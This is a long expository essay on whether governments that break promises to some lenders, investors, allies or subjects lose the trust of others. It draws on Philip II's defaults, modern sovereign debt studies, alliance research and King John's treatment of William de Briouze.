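Philip II, who ruled Spain from 1556 to 1598, was at war for all but six months of his reign. *Lending to the Borrower from Hell* (Drelichman and Voth, 2011) examines 438 contracts between him and his bankers. He paid the holders of his long-term bonds, called juros, out of particular taxes. His short-term loans, called asientos, were backed by his general credit, and Genoese bankers supplied about two thirds of them.

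The king stopped paying his bankers four times, twice soon after he came to the throne and again in 1575 and 1596. He never rescheduled his bonds, called juros, although in 1575 he suspended payment on those that bankers held as collateral. He kept paying most bondholders, so these were selective defaults.

The default of 1575 covered 12.3 million ducats, nearly two years' revenue. The king was fighting in the Mediterranean and in Flanders and badly needed new loans. He discussed private deals in which individual bankers would lend him more in return for an exemption from the default, but no banker made such a deal. The Genoese and the king's other bankers stopped lending, and no newcomer took their place. In 1577 the king agreed to repay 62 percent on average, and the bankers made him a new loan of 4.2 million ducats.

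Scholars disagree about what gave the bankers this power. In *The Theory of Sovereign Debt and Spain under Philip II* (1996, published as an article in 1998), Conklin argues that besides refusing to lend, the bankers could stop carrying the king's money to his army in Flanders, as they did after the default. In November 1576 the unpaid troops mutinied and sacked Antwerp, and shortly afterwards the king began negotiating again. This fits Bulow and Rogoff's view that lenders need a penalty beyond the loss of future credit.

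Drelichman and Voth conclude from the contracts and the bankers' letters that such sanctions were ineffective. They attribute the boycott to the way the Genoese lent, in overlapping partnerships whose members held collateral for one another. Anyone who lent to the king during the boycott risked losing whatever his partners held for him or owed him. If a banker could earn 15 on a private loan to the king, but his partners then kept 40 of his money, he would be 25 worse off.

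Bankers outside this network had no partners to fear. Drelichman and Voth think these bankers stayed away because they expected the king to default on them too. Suppose a newcomer lent 100 at 12 percent. When the loan fell due, the king could put the 112 he owed towards a settlement with the Genoese, who could lend him far more in future. Von der Fehr and Harbord's merchant takes a similar risk if he returns to a city before a boycott has ended.

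The king also had nowhere safe to put his savings. A Genoese banker once failed to return 300,000 ducats he was holding for the Crown. A king who can't rely on getting his deposits back can't save the money he owes and live on it, as the defaulter does in Bulow and Rogoff's argument.

Conklin also disagrees with Drelichman and Voth about whether lenders excused the king when he was short of money. Conklin notes that Philip neither defaulted nor asked the Genoese for easier terms after losing the Armada in 1588, the worst shock of the reign. Drelichman and Voth find that revenue had been below trend for several years before each default, which makes it more likely that the bankers saw the defaults as excusable. In a 2014 book with the same main title, they describe loan contracts that reduced the king's payments in bad times, so some lenders had agreed in advance to share his losses.

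Álvarez-Nogal and Chamley (2014) argue instead that the king suspended payments in 1575 to put pressure on the cities of Castile, whose assembly limited how much long-term debt he could issue. The Genoese had borrowed widely within Castile, so when the king stopped paying them, credit froze throughout the country. Trade fairs stopped and banks failed. The suspension lasted until the cities agreed to double the revenue they had committed to the Crown. If this is right, some lenders may have stayed away because they had no money to lend, whatever they thought of the king.

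The boycott is also weak evidence of how bankers would have responded if the king had cheated only one of them, because in 1575 he stopped paying nearly all of them at once, so most had a grievance of their own. The contracts provide some evidence of what happened after smaller breaches. More than a fifth refer in detail to earlier agreements that the king had not fully kept. He and his bankers renegotiated all the time, and lending continued.

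### Governments that choose whom to pay

Modern governments have also paid some lenders and not others. In August 1998 Russia stopped paying on its short-term rouble bonds. It later defaulted on debts inherited from the Soviet Union too, but kept paying the dollar bonds it had issued since independence. The price of those bonds still collapsed. Their holders may have been reacting to the defaults, but they also had good reason to doubt that Russia could keep paying, because the rouble was collapsing and oil was cheap.

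Ecuador's default in 2008 is informative because the government could have paid. President Rafael Correa called two of the country's bonds illegitimate and stopped paying on them, but kept paying on a third. In 2009 the government bought back most of the repudiated bonds at about 35 cents on the dollar. It returned to the bond market in 2014, when investors lent it 2 billion dollars for ten years at 7.95 percent, more than five percentage points above what the United States was paying. Some of that extra interest may have been a response to the repudiation. But Ecuador had also defaulted in 1999 and depended heavily on oil, so the interest rate on one bond can't show how much.

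Argentina cheated some of its bondholders without missing a payment. From 2007 its statistics office understated inflation, which reduced what the government owed on bonds linked to the official price index. Payments on its dollar bonds were unaffected because they did not depend on Argentine prices. Even so, the economists Juan Morelli and Matías Moretti estimated in 2023 that the false figures significantly raised the extra interest investors demanded on Argentina's debt.

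This episode is better evidence of lost trust than a default in a recession, because understating inflation saved the government money, which should have made it easier to pay everyone else. It is still not conclusive, because false statistics made the economy harder to judge, which could worry a lender who had no opinion about the government's honesty. The same government also took over the country's private pension funds in 2008, so investors had more than one breach to react to. All the breaches concerned financial promises, so the episode does not show whether a default alarms allies or workers.

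### Who lends after a default

Graf von Luckner and Horn (2025), in *Beyond Market Exclusion*, follow individual lenders over a much larger number of defaults. They use confidential World Bank records of 54,881 loans and bonds through which public borrowers in 120 developing and emerging economies borrowed from private foreign lenders between 1970 and 2020. They identify 1,886 banks and other institutions by name but have to treat all bondholders as a single creditor.

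Earlier studies usually counted a government as shut out of the market until its total debt to private lenders began to rise. That can be misleading, because if a government borrows 100 from one bank and repays 150 to others, its total debt falls even though one bank was willing to lend. Ecuador's total debt to private foreign lenders fell for six years after its default in 1999, but some banks made it new loans throughout that period.

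Graf von Luckner and Horn count a government as having regained access to credit when its debt to any one lender rises. By this measure, the median defaulter regained access after 9 months, compared with 36 months when measured by total debt. More than three quarters of defaulters borrowed again before settling with the lenders they had stopped paying.

About 45 percent of defaulting governments got a loan within a year from a bank to which they owed nothing. Existing lenders sometimes lend a defaulter more money so that it can pay them the interest it owes, but these banks had no such reason to lend. They also knew about the default, so the result counts heavily against the idea that everyone shuns a government that has broken its word.

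After a default, the number of creditors fell by about half within roughly five years, and on average more than half of a government's private foreign creditors never lent to it again. The creditors that lent afterwards tended to specialise in risky borrowers. Brazil defaulted in 1982 and did not regain its former standing with more cautious lenders until the early 2000s.

The amount of new lending fell too. Graf von Luckner and Horn compare each bank's lending to a defaulter with its lending to other countries in the same year, so a bank that cut lending everywhere because of its own problems doesn't count as having reacted to the default. By this measure, new credit fell by an average of 53 percent, with the largest fall, of more than 80 percent, around the fourth year.

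They explain these results with a model in which lenders differ in how much risk they accept. A government's reputation is the probability that it will not default, and each lender has a minimum reputation below which he won't lend. The further the government's reputation is above that minimum, the more willing he is to lend. Suppose the minimums are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a default lowers the government's reputation from 0.8 to 0.4. Half of the lenders who were active before the default stop lending, the rest become more cautious, and total willingness to lend falls by three quarters. Lenders can leave in this way without organising a boycott and without having lost money themselves.

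In this model somebody always lends, because if nobody did, the government would have no debts to default on, its reputation would be perfect, and lenders would return. This is bad for a bank that the government no longer needs, because a government that cheats the bank will lose some other lenders but can go on borrowing from those who care least.

Graf von Luckner and Horn acknowledge that their comparison between banks does not separate a loss of trust from economic trouble in the defaulting country. If the country falls into recession in the year it defaults, every bank has a reason to lend it less, and the estimate includes that effect. They also classify defaults by country, so a bank the government kept paying and one it stopped paying both count as lenders to a defaulter.

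Banks that had lent to the government before the default, and kept up the relationship, gradually returned to their earlier level of lending. But total new credit was still about 75 percent below its previous level ten years later. Graf von Luckner and Horn infer that new lenders were slow to arrive. Some of these lenders, who had not been cheated themselves, may have been put off by how the government had treated others. Changes in world credit markets may also explain some of the difference, and a comparison of totals can't separate out their effect.

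For governments that borrowed again, loans from the same bank became only about 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points more expensive in the third to fifth years. *(At Least) Four Theories for Sovereign Default* (Eberhardt, 2021) reports that Luis Catão and Rui Mano found a much larger premium, 3.5 percentage points, for modern defaulters in the first years after their return to the market. Graf von Luckner and Horn's lower figure probably understates how wary lenders became, because it covers only loans that were actually made. If a bank asked for 15 percent and the government refused, that rate does not appear in their data.

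### A rule that made traders take sides

Bond buyers reacted much more severely than banks. More than half of the defaulters in Graf von Luckner and Horn's data issued no new international bond for ten years.

The London Stock Exchange set an early precedent in 1827. After Spain tried to list a new bond while in default on its old ones, the exchange's committee announced that it would not recognise dealings in new bonds from any foreign government that had failed to pay the dividend on earlier loans. This applied even to a trader who had never owned a Spanish bond and thought the new one a bargain. Holders of old bonds could therefore rely on the rule to deter traders who had no grievance of their own.

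The rule worked like one of Greif's embargoes, with the exchange in place of the guild. It also gave some protection to a lender who would never lend to Spain again, because Spain needed the exchange and could not use it until he was paid. Banks that negotiate private loans today are under no such rule, which may be one reason defaulters find it easier to borrow from banks than from bondholders. But bondholders are also numerous and can't supervise a borrower as closely as a bank can, so they might be more cautious even if the rule had never existed.

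### Protecting one lender and exposing another

A lender who fears that a borrower will stop needing it can ask for a contract that is hard to break. Patrick Bolton and Olivier Jeanne argued that this may only shift the danger to other lenders. Donaldson, Kremens and Piacentino (2022), in *Sovereign Bond Restructuring*, tested this idea using a court case about a Brazilian soybean company.

The company had repeatedly persuaded its bondholders to accept lower interest by paying those who voted for the change. Such payments can lead each holder to agree to a change that harms them all. Suppose the company offers 2 percent of a bond's value, and a holder who refuses has a 10 percent chance of winning full payment in court. The holder is better off accepting any cut of up to 20 percent. If the chance of winning falls to 5 percent, the holder will accept a cut of up to 40 percent. Two holders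 sued, and in May 2012 the English High Court ruled that the payments were legal.

The ruling made it easier for the many governments that issue bonds under English law to impose losses on those bondholders. Over two trading days, yields on the affected bonds rose by 0.09 to 0.14 percentage points compared with bonds from countries that had none under English law. Yields on the affected countries' other bonds rose by almost as much, 0.10 to 0.13 points. Under the burglar-alarm theory, those other bonds should have become safer, because English-law bondholders were now an easier target.

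Donaldson and colleagues attribute this to a higher chance of default. If a government can impose larger losses on one class of bondholder, it gains more by defaulting, and their main model assumes that it would default on all bondholders at once. Suppose a default would cost English-law holders 30 percent and other holders 60 percent, and the ruling raises the English-law loss to 30.5 percent and the chance of default from 5 to 5.1 percent. Expected losses then rise by 0.056 percentage points for English-law holders and 0.060 points for the others. The increase is slightly larger for the others, even though the ruling did not change their contracts, because they would lose more in a default.

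The study separates this effect from shared economic causes better than any study of actual defaults. The dispute over a soybean company had nothing to do with these governments' finances, and other court decisions had similar results. But no government had broken a promise, so investors had learned nothing about any government's character, and the rise in yields is not a reputation spillover.

It does show that a lender can benefit when the law protects somebody else, but only on the assumption that the government defaults on everyone or nobody. If the government could default on only one class of bondholder with little harm to itself, as Ecuador tried to do, a well-protected lender might again be safer at the expense of other lenders.

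### Default and expropriation

In Cole and Kehoe's model, a government that cheats either lenders or companies might as well cheat both at once. *Sovereign Theft* (Tomz and Wright 2008) examines whether governments behave this way by comparing defaults with expropriations of foreign companies from 1929 to 2004.

A government's rewards for good behaviour can be narrow, depending on how it treats one kind of investor, or broad, kept only if it treats every kind well. Suppose a government gets a benefit worth 6 if it honours both its debts and its investors' property, 1 if it honours only one of them, and nothing if it honours neither. If default and expropriation would each gain it 2, it would honour both, because 6 is more than the 3 it would have after one breach or the 4 after two. If each breach would gain it 4, it would commit both and have 8, compared with 5 after one breach and 6 after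 none. It would not commit just one breach in either case. If it instead got a separate reward of 3 for honouring each, it would default whenever that gained it more than 3, and might still leave foreign companies alone.

Over the whole period, the same countries tended to both default and expropriate, as a count of the states listed in the data shows. The timing on its own looks like evidence against a general reputation, because defaults were most common in the 1930s and the 1980s, and expropriations in the 1970s.

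| | Never expropriated | Expropriated at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Never defaulted | 53 | 14 |
| Defaulted at least once | 35 | 60 |

Of the states that defaulted, 63 percent also expropriated foreign companies at some point, compared with 21 percent of those that never defaulted. An investor who knew only that a country had defaulted would therefore have had good reason to worry about expropriation, though not necessarily in the year of the default. This pattern fits poorly with Downs and Jones's view that a state's reliability depends on the particular agreement and not on any basic trait.

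Weak courts or unstable politics could produce both kinds of breach without one causing the other. Even then, an investor might treat a default as a warning, unless he could already see how weak the courts were.

The timing is weaker evidence against a general reputation than it first appears. Tomz and Wright point out that in the 1970s foreigners had much of their money in direct investments, which governments could seize, while by the 1980s more of it was in loans. Governments may simply have taken whatever foreign money was available. Many of the defaults also came during severe slumps, when lenders and investors may have excused them. A government whose default was excused would still have had a good reputation to protect, and so a reason not to seize factories.

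Debt is also most burdensome in a slump, while a foreign company is most profitable in a boom. Suppose foreigners own 40 percent of a mine that earns 300 in a good year and 100 in a bad one. The government would gain 120 by seizing their share in the good year and 40 in the bad one. A government that is not desperate for money will therefore be more tempted to seize the mine in the good year. In Tomz and Wright's models, this explains the separate waves only if the rewards are narrow. If they were broad, a government that seized the mine would usually default as well.

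In *Sovereign defaults and expropriations* (2012), Eden, Kraay and Qian found a similar pattern in developing countries since the 1970s. Defaults and expropriations tended to occur in the same countries over the long run, but they were not correlated in the short run. Defaults were more likely after a rapid build-up of debt and when growth was low. Expropriations had no systematic connection with growth. They were less likely under right-wing governments and much more likely in countries that had expropriated before.

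If recessions lead to defaults and ideology leads to expropriations, the two will seldom coincide, even if investors closely watch how governments treat lenders. Both studies also cover what governments did, not how investors responded. They count against the prediction that a government will break all its promises at once, but they don't show that investors ignore defaults.

### Investors from the cheated country

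Eberhardt summarises work by Miguel Fuentes and Diego Saravia, who found that after a default, direct investment fell significantly from the countries whose lenders had lost money. The reaction spread from lending to direct investment, even though the companies that build factories are seldom the banks that made the loans. But if investors had simply learned that the government was dishonest, those from every country should have been equally alarmed. A reaction from the creditors' own countries suggests retaliation, or a belief that the government treats foreigners differently according to their nationality.

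Andrew Rose found that trade between debtor and creditor countries fell after defaults, which could mean that the creditors were punishing the debtors. José Vicente Martinez and Guido Sandleris then found that trade fell more with countries that were not creditors and so had no losses to retaliate for. Those countries may have lost trust in the defaulter, but a country in crisis also buys less from everyone, and its traders find it harder to get credit.

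In *The Shield of Nationality* (2015), the political scientist Rachel Wellhausen argued that foreign companies respond mainly when a government breaks a contract with a company from their own country. Companies of one nationality depend on the same diplomats and investment treaties, so they expect to face similar risks. Companies from elsewhere may even gain if a competitor leaves. A government that hosts investors from many countries can therefore mistreat those from one country without losing much investment from the others.

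The condition g ≤ s × V shows how much difference this could make. Suppose a government's dealings with foreign companies are worth 270 to it, and it could gain 100 by breaking a contract with one of them. Suppose also that all companies of the victim's nationality would then leave, but no others would. If those companies account for 90 percent of the dealings, the government would lose 243, so it does better to keep the contract. If they account for 10 percent, it would lose only 27, so it does better to break it. Each company is much less safe in the second case, even though the government's dealings with foreign companies are worth the same in total.

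This pattern also helps to distinguish distrust from economic trouble. A recession would discourage companies of every nationality, so it is unlikely to be the reason if only companies from the victim's country leave. But a quarrel between the two governments could have caused both the departures and the broken contract.

Many governments sign treaties that let foreign investors take them to arbitration at the World Bank's centre for investment disputes. In a 2011 study, Todd Allee and Clint Peinhardt found that these treaties attracted investment, but that a government received less of it after an investor brought a case, and less still if it lost. A crisis can cause both lawsuits and a fall in investment, as in Argentina after 2001. The additional fall after a lost case is harder to attribute to a crisis, because governments that won their cases may have been through one too. This suggests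 that investors reacted to the ruling, although a government that loses may also have behaved worse than one that wins.

The response to a default at home may matter more to a government than the response abroad. In *The Economics and Law of Sovereign Debt and Default*, Panizza, Sturzenegger and Zettelmeyer reviewed the research on why governments repay. They found limited support for theories based on foreign sanctions or exclusion from international markets, and more support for those based on the domestic costs of default.

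### The reserves that Russia kept abroad

Governments lend as well as borrow. A central bank that holds euros or dollars abroad relies on foreign governments to let it use them. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments immobilised about 300 billion dollars of its central bank's reserves, which Russia still owned but could no longer use. Most of these reserves were in the European Union, chiefly at Euroclear, a securities depository in Belgium.

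Some of Ukraine's supporters have called on governments to confiscate Russia's reserves held in Europe. Belgium and the European Central Bank warned that other countries might then stop trusting Europe with their own reserves. Such a loss of trust would be a reputation spillover. Europe could expect little cooperation from Russia anyway, but it needed other central banks to keep holding euros.

The International Monetary Fund's figures show no large move out of the euro after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The euro made up about a fifth of the reserves whose currency central banks disclose, both before the invasion and three years after it. But the figures don't show where central banks keep their euros, so a move from one depository to another wouldn't appear in them. Central banks also bought more than 1,000 tonnes of gold a year from 2022 to 2024, about twice as much as in a typical year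 of the previous decade, according to the World Gold Council. No foreign government can immobilise gold that a country keeps at home. But inflation and the fear of a wider war also made gold more attractive, so these purchases don't show how much trust other holders had lost.

The governments that hold these reserves may also disagree about what the case means for them. A government with no plans to invade anybody may think its own money is safe, while one that expects a serious conflict with the West has more reason to move its reserves, even if it thinks Russia deserved its treatment. In December 2025 the European Union made the immobilisation indefinite. It then decided to borrow 90 billion euros jointly to support Ukraine instead of using the Russian assets, which left the warning about confiscation untested.

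## Whether allies react when another ally is abandoned

A small state that loses much of its trust in its protector may stay in the alliance because it may have no other option. Breaking an alliance may therefore affect the terms on which other states will ally with the offender more than the number willing to do so. A central bank has more choice, because if it stops trusting a foreign depository, it can buy gold and keep it at home.

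### Whether violators find new allies

Most earlier research on reputation in security affairs looked at crises, in which it is often unclear what anyone had promised. Gibler (2008), in *The Costs of Reneging*, studied alliances because their members make specific promises publicly in a treaty. He recorded whether a state's current leader had violated an earlier alliance, and found that leaders who had done so were less likely to form new ones. Their record also affected the disputes their states got into.

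*Reliability, Reputation, and Alliance Formation* (Crescenzi, Kathman and colleagues, 2012) used alliance data from 1816 to 2000. It attached the record to the state instead of the leader and gave violations less weight as time passed. States with a reputation for upholding their agreements were significantly more likely to join later alliances. The two studies found effects in the same direction but differ on whether the reputation belongs to the leader or the state. A new president inherits his predecessor's record only if it belongs to the state.

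Kimball and Alatassi (2009), in *Previous commitments & future promises*, doubted that states that break alliances have much trouble finding new partners. They looked at 60 states whose alliances had ended before 1950. Of the 18 that had broken an alliance, 17 formed another after 1949, compared with 31 of the 42 that had not broken one.

This is a weak test of whether violations do any harm, because the states had more than half a century to find a partner. Suppose a state with a clean record has a 10 percent chance of forming an alliance in any year, and a violation halves that chance. About 94 percent of violators would still form at least one alliance over 56 years.

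The violators also tended to be states that others wanted as allies. Kimball and Alatassi summarise a 2003 study by Brett Ashley Leeds of alliances and wars between 1816 and 1944, which found that major powers were more likely than minor ones to break their commitments. They often broke promises to minor powers, which usually kept theirs to major powers, as we would expect if governments mainly keep promises to allies they need.

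Partners may also consider when a violation happened. *How International Reputation Matters* (LeVeck and Narang, 2017) found that states were more likely to form alliances with a past violator if it had defaulted in "harder times", when many other states were defaulting too. As with a default after a failed harvest, observers learn little from a breach that even a reliable state might have committed. A government that wants to drop a minor ally would therefore probably lose less trust if it waited until other governments were dropping theirs.

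These findings show that a state's conduct towards one ally affects its relations with others, which Downs and Jones would accept. Because they all concern alliances, they don't show whether lenders or investors care. They also provide little evidence about dispensable allies, because the usual measures count each abandonment as one violation, whether the ally is a tiny state or a great power.

### Paying more for an alliance

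Suppose a state has ten prospective allies and would normally gain 10 from each. If it breaks a promise and two of them then refuse to deal with it, it loses 20. If all ten still sign but insist on terms that reduce its gain from each to 7, it loses 30. Someone who counted its treaties would notice the damage only in the first case, although it is greater in the second.

Mattes (2012), in *Reputation, Symmetry, and Alliance Design*, looked for such terms in bilateral alliances between 1919 and 2001. She expected states to ask a partner with a history of violations for terms that make it harder to back out later. The treaty might specify more precisely when each side has to help, tie military help to cooperation on other matters, or set up joint military institutions.

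She expected to find this mainly among states of similar strength, and the data generally fit that expectation. A major power needs such terms less because it doesn't depend on a weak partner's help. A weak state would want to impose them on an unreliable major power but can't. So a major power that abandons one small ally may lose little in its dealings with the next, even if the next one trusts it less.

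Narang and LeVeck (2019), in *International reputation and alliance portfolios*, study what kinds of alliance unreliable states end up in. They count how many bilateral alliances each state had violated, using a list of 71 violations between 1919 and 1989. The list includes cases in which a government simply declared an alliance over or broke off diplomatic relations. They then examine 602 occasions up to 2001 when a state joined an alliance that required members to fight.

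Each past violation made it about 4 percent more likely that the new alliance had three or more members. Narang and LeVeck compare this to an investor spreading money over many assets. A state with one ally has nobody left if that ally breaks its promise, but in an alliance of seven, roughly the average size of the larger pacts, five others could still help. The effect is small. Adding a state's violations to their statistical model raised the share of variation it explained by only one percentage point, to about 30 percent.

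A place in a large alliance may be worth more to an unreliable state than a treaty with one neighbour, so the result shows that partners take precautions, but not that those precautions leave the violator worse off. Within the larger alliances, members with more violations also tended to be militarily stronger. Narang and LeVeck think other members accept the risk for the sake of that strength, much as investors buy risky bonds that pay high interest. But if strong states break more alliances anyway, as Leeds found, the same pattern could appear even if members weren't accepting risk in exchange for strength.

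States with an unreliable partner also seem to seek other allies. Across 1,832 yearly observations of states with at least one bilateral alliance, one more violation by a state's least reliable partner was associated with about 5 percent more bilateral alliances. Narang and LeVeck urge caution about this figure because the cause could run the other way, with more alliances making a state more likely to have an unreliable partner. For example, if one state in ten has a bad record, the chance of having at least one such ally rises from 10 percent for a state with one ally to 41 percent for a state with five.

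The consequences of breaking a security commitment can extend beyond treaties. Blandford, a lawyer, points out that such violations have led other states to form alliances against the violator, rivals to arm, and others to withhold informal cooperation. His argument concerns states that had bound themselves in order to show restraint and looked threatening when they broke their commitments. A state that fails to defend an ally breaks its word by doing too little, so its neighbours have less reason to fear it.

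### Allies who prefer disloyalty

American leaders have often assumed that letting down one ally makes the others lose confidence in the United States. Some commentators warn, for example, that if the United States abandoned Taiwan in a war with China, its alliance with Japan might not survive. Henry (2020), in *What Allies Want*, agrees that what happens in one alliance affects others, but thinks that letting down one ally can either lower or raise the others' confidence. In his account, allies want a patron they can rely on, and a patron that is very loyal to another ally is sometimes less reliable for them.

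An ally may fear that its patron will abandon it when it needs help, or draw it into a war over something it doesn't care about, which scholars call entrapment. A patron that stands by a reckless ally reduces its other allies' fear of abandonment but increases their fear of entrapment. It may also use up troops and weapons that those allies would like available for their own defense.

Henry's case is the First Taiwan Strait Crisis of 1954–55, in which the People's Republic of China attacked small islands near its coast that the Republic of China, the government on Taiwan, still held. The United States was reluctant to force the Republic of China to back down. According to Henry, other American allies encouraged the United States to do so because they feared the dispute would lead to war.

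A hypothetical example shows why allies might disagree about a patron's decision to abandon one of them. Suppose each remaining ally considers both the chance that the patron will defend it and the chance that a war over the abandoned ally will reach it. It loses one point for every percentage point by which it thinks the first chance has fallen, and gains one point for every percentage point by which it thinks the second has fallen.

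| Observing ally | Fall in the chance that the patron defends it | Fall in the chance of being drawn into war | Net effect on the ally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby, hosts the patron's bases | 10 points | 15 points | +5 |
| Distant | 10 points | 3 points | −7 |
| Nearby, with a similar dispute of its own | 40 points | 15 points | −25 |

All three allies trust the patron's promise less, but the one in the top row is still glad the patron broke it. If most of a patron's other allies are in that position, then s in the condition g ≤ s × V is negative. The patron would have a reason to break the promise even if this saved it nothing, because its other allies would value the patron more afterwards. A dispensable ally in a dangerous place is most at risk, since its vulnerability makes the others want the patron to keep out.

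During the Korean War, the American government thought its European allies would take any weakness in Korea as a bad sign. According to a New Republic article on the withdrawal from Afghanistan, French leaders were more concerned that American resolve would start a major war over a place of little strategic importance.

In *Reliability and Alliance Interdependence* (2022), Henry adds that a patron can use this to show its allies what behaviour it will accept, by declining to support one that behaves badly. Like the government in Barbara Walter's account that fights one separatist group to discourage the rest, such a patron wants the others to notice how it treated that ally.

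The crisis is better evidence about loyalty than about broken promises. The defence treaty that the United States signed with the Republic of China in December 1954 named Taiwan and the nearby Pescadores but not the islands along the mainland coast, so Washington could have refused to defend those islands without violating the treaty's text. An ally that wanted Washington to refuse might have reacted very differently if the United States had abandoned Taiwan itself.

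An ally's relief at avoiding a war may also fade sooner than its doubts about a patron that abandoned another ally. If it is later attacked itself, it may remember that the patron left someone else to fight alone. Mercer would disagree, because his theory holds that observers attribute behavior they welcome to circumstances and don't use it to predict later behavior.

### How South Koreans saw the fall of Kabul

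The American withdrawal from Afghanistan in August 2021 gave researchers a recent case to study. The Afghan government collapsed as the last troops were leaving, and many people in Washington predicted that allies elsewhere would lose confidence in the United States. Others, including the political scientists Ronald Krebs and Jennifer Spindel, thought allies outside the region might be reassured, because it would have more money, equipment and attention for them.

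Good Authority's *Did withdrawal from Afghanistan harm U.S. credibility* describes surveys that D. G. Kim, Joshua Byun and Jiyoung Ko ran in the United States, South Korea and China in early 2022. They reminded some respondents of the withdrawal and compared their answers with those of respondents who weren't reminded. The reminder affected what Americans thought foreigners would conclude. It had no statistically significant effect on how confident South Korean or Chinese respondents were that the United States would support South Korea militarily, and the estimated effect was slightly positive.

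Such an experiment tests whether a reminder of the withdrawal makes people more doubtful than they already are, so it can miss damage that has already happened. By 2022 nearly everyone had heard about Kabul. If the withdrawal had lowered South Koreans' confidence from 70 to 60 percent the previous summer, those who received the reminder and those who didn't would both have been at 60, and the experiment would have shown no effect.

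South Koreans do care about an ally's reliability when they are told about it directly in a survey. Leppo's *Crafting Commitment* varied how reliable an alliance partner was in survey questions for South Korean citizens. When the partner was unreliable, they trusted the agreement less and wanted the two countries' forces to be less closely integrated. Together with the reminder experiment, this suggests that South Koreans saw the withdrawal as poor evidence about their own alliance. They had reason to, because the United States had a defence treaty with South Korea and tens of thousands of troops there, but no treaty obliged it to keep fighting for the Afghan government.

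The citizens Leppo surveyed wanted fewer joint institutions with an unreliable ally, whereas the states of similar strength in Mattes's study tended to build more of them to bind such a partner. Closer integration makes it harder for a partner to leave, but it also does more harm if the partner leaves anyway. A country that depends on a much stronger ally may think more about that harm, since it has little power to make the ally keep its word.

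### Ukraine and the governments that armed

Governments may arm or seek other partners because they doubt an ally, but they also do so when an enemy becomes more dangerous. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, President Biden promised to defend "every inch" of NATO territory. IGCC, the University of California's institute on global conflict, notes that Poland nevertheless raised its military budget by 60 percent and asked to host American nuclear weapons. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania also announced large increases. The United States had not broken any promise to these countries, and was sending weapons to Ukraine at the time.

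In early March 2025, after a public quarrel between the American and Ukrainian presidents, the Trump administration suspended military aid to Ukraine and stopped sharing intelligence with it for about a week. The United States had promised to respect Ukraine's borders in the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, when Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory, but it had never promised to fight for Ukraine. Other states could still see the suspension as a sign of how quickly American support might end.

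Later that month Germany amended its constitution so that it could borrow more for defence. In June NATO members set a goal of spending 5 percent of national income on defence and related security by 2035. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Poles with a favourable view of the United States fell by about 30 percentage points between 2024 and 2025.

Ukraine's treatment was only one of several causes of these reactions, so they don't clearly show that a state has a single reputation. Russia was still a threat, and Trump had long demanded that allies spend more. His administration had also threatened allies with tariffs and pressed Denmark to give up Greenland, so Europeans had grievances of their own. Friedrich Merz, soon to become German chancellor, called for Europe to become independent of the United States in February, before the aid to Ukraine stopped. The Pew question was about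 the United States in general, and a Pole could have answered it with tariffs in mind.

The allies armed themselves but stayed in the alliance. NATO's European members kept relying on American forces and weapons that they could not quickly replace. For a patron that cares only about having allies, such a loss of trust may do little harm for years. It does more harm if the patron later wants something that only a trusting ally would give, such as bases or support in a distant war. An ally that has spent ten years building its own forces can more easily refuse.

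### Promises that governments did not break

Studies of broken alliances can underestimate how much a government loses when others trust it less, because governments can be expected to break the promises that are least damaging to break. Suppose there are a hundred alliances, and a government would gain 50 by breaking its word in any of them. In thirty of them it would lose 20 because others trusted it less, and in the other seventy it would lose 100. Governments would break thirty promises and keep seventy. A scholar who measured the damage after each breach would put it at 20, although the average across all the alliances is 76, because the data would leave out the larger losses that deterred governments from breaking the other seventy promises.

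Adversaries also affect which promises are tested. In 2000 Leeds and two colleagues reported that states honoured about 75 percent of their alliance commitments in war. *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (2018) extended the data to 1816 to 2003 and lowered the figure to 50 percent. But Leeds also found that states are more likely to start a conflict with a country whose allies look unreliable. If strong promises deter attack, weak ones will be over-represented among those tested in war, and both percentages may understate how faithful allies are.

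The bias can also exaggerate the effect of breaking an alliance. Kimball and Alatassi cite a study by Leeds and Burcu Savun of bilateral alliances formed between 1816 and 1989. A change in a member's military power raised the risk of a broken alliance by 152 percent, and a change in a member's political institutions raised it by 77 percent. A state that has just had a revolution may therefore break its alliances and also have trouble finding new ones, because other states can't predict what it will do. A statistical study could then attribute all of that trouble to the broken alliances, even though the revolution caused some of it.

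Governments that expect to suffer badly for breaking a promise can also promise less. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds argue in *Careful Commitments* that leaders of democracies do this, citing alliance treaties signed between 1815 and 2003. Alliances among democracies were more likely to require members to consult in a crisis instead of committing them in advance to fight. A small state that looks for a protector with a good reputation to lose may find that such a protector will promise only to consult it.

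## How subjects and workers react when others are cheated

A state that no longer trusts its protector can sometimes find another, but most subjects have to keep living under a ruler who has cheated their neighbours. Their distrust may do him little harm unless they can act on it. But he needs their taxes and often their military service, and they can withhold both if enough of them act together.

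### King John and William de Briouze

William de Briouze was one of King John's closest supporters. Boulter's *The Career of William III de Briouze* describes how he helped John to the English throne in 1199, then captured John's nephew and rival, Arthur of Brittany, and handed him over. William lost his lands in Normandy when the French conquered it in 1204. John had granted him the lordship of Limerick in Ireland, which William promised to pay for in instalments.

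After losing Normandy, John wanted more from Ireland. In 1206 he began to bring the country around Limerick under royal administration. Veach and O'Keeffe note that he confiscated land there that he had only recently granted to Briouze. The great landholders of Ireland rebelled the following winter and won. Veach (2014), in *King John and royal control in Ireland*, recounts that the more prudent of them then made peace with John, but Briouze reportedly refused a summons to court. John seized Limerick, pursued him across England and Wales, and in 1210 followed him to Ireland with an army. Briouze's wife Matilda and their eldest son became John's prisoners and, according to chroniclers, starved to death. Briouze died in exile the next year.

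King John evidently cared what his other barons thought of his treatment of William de Briouze. In 1210 he sent them an open letter, edited and translated in Crouch (2010), *The Complaint of King John against William de Briouze*. John claimed in it that he had acted because Briouze had not paid what he owed for Limerick. If the barons believed him, they would have thought that Briouze had broken the bargain first. But many of them also owed the king more than they could easily pay, so the letter may not have reassured them. The chronicler Roger of Wendover gave another reason for John's actions, that Briouze's wife, Matilda, had spoken openly about John's supposed murder of his nephew Arthur.

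Other landholders in Ireland were the first to help Briouze, sheltering him for two years. They had their own reasons to help, since they had fought John themselves in 1207 and one of them, Walter de Lacy, was Briouze's son-in-law.

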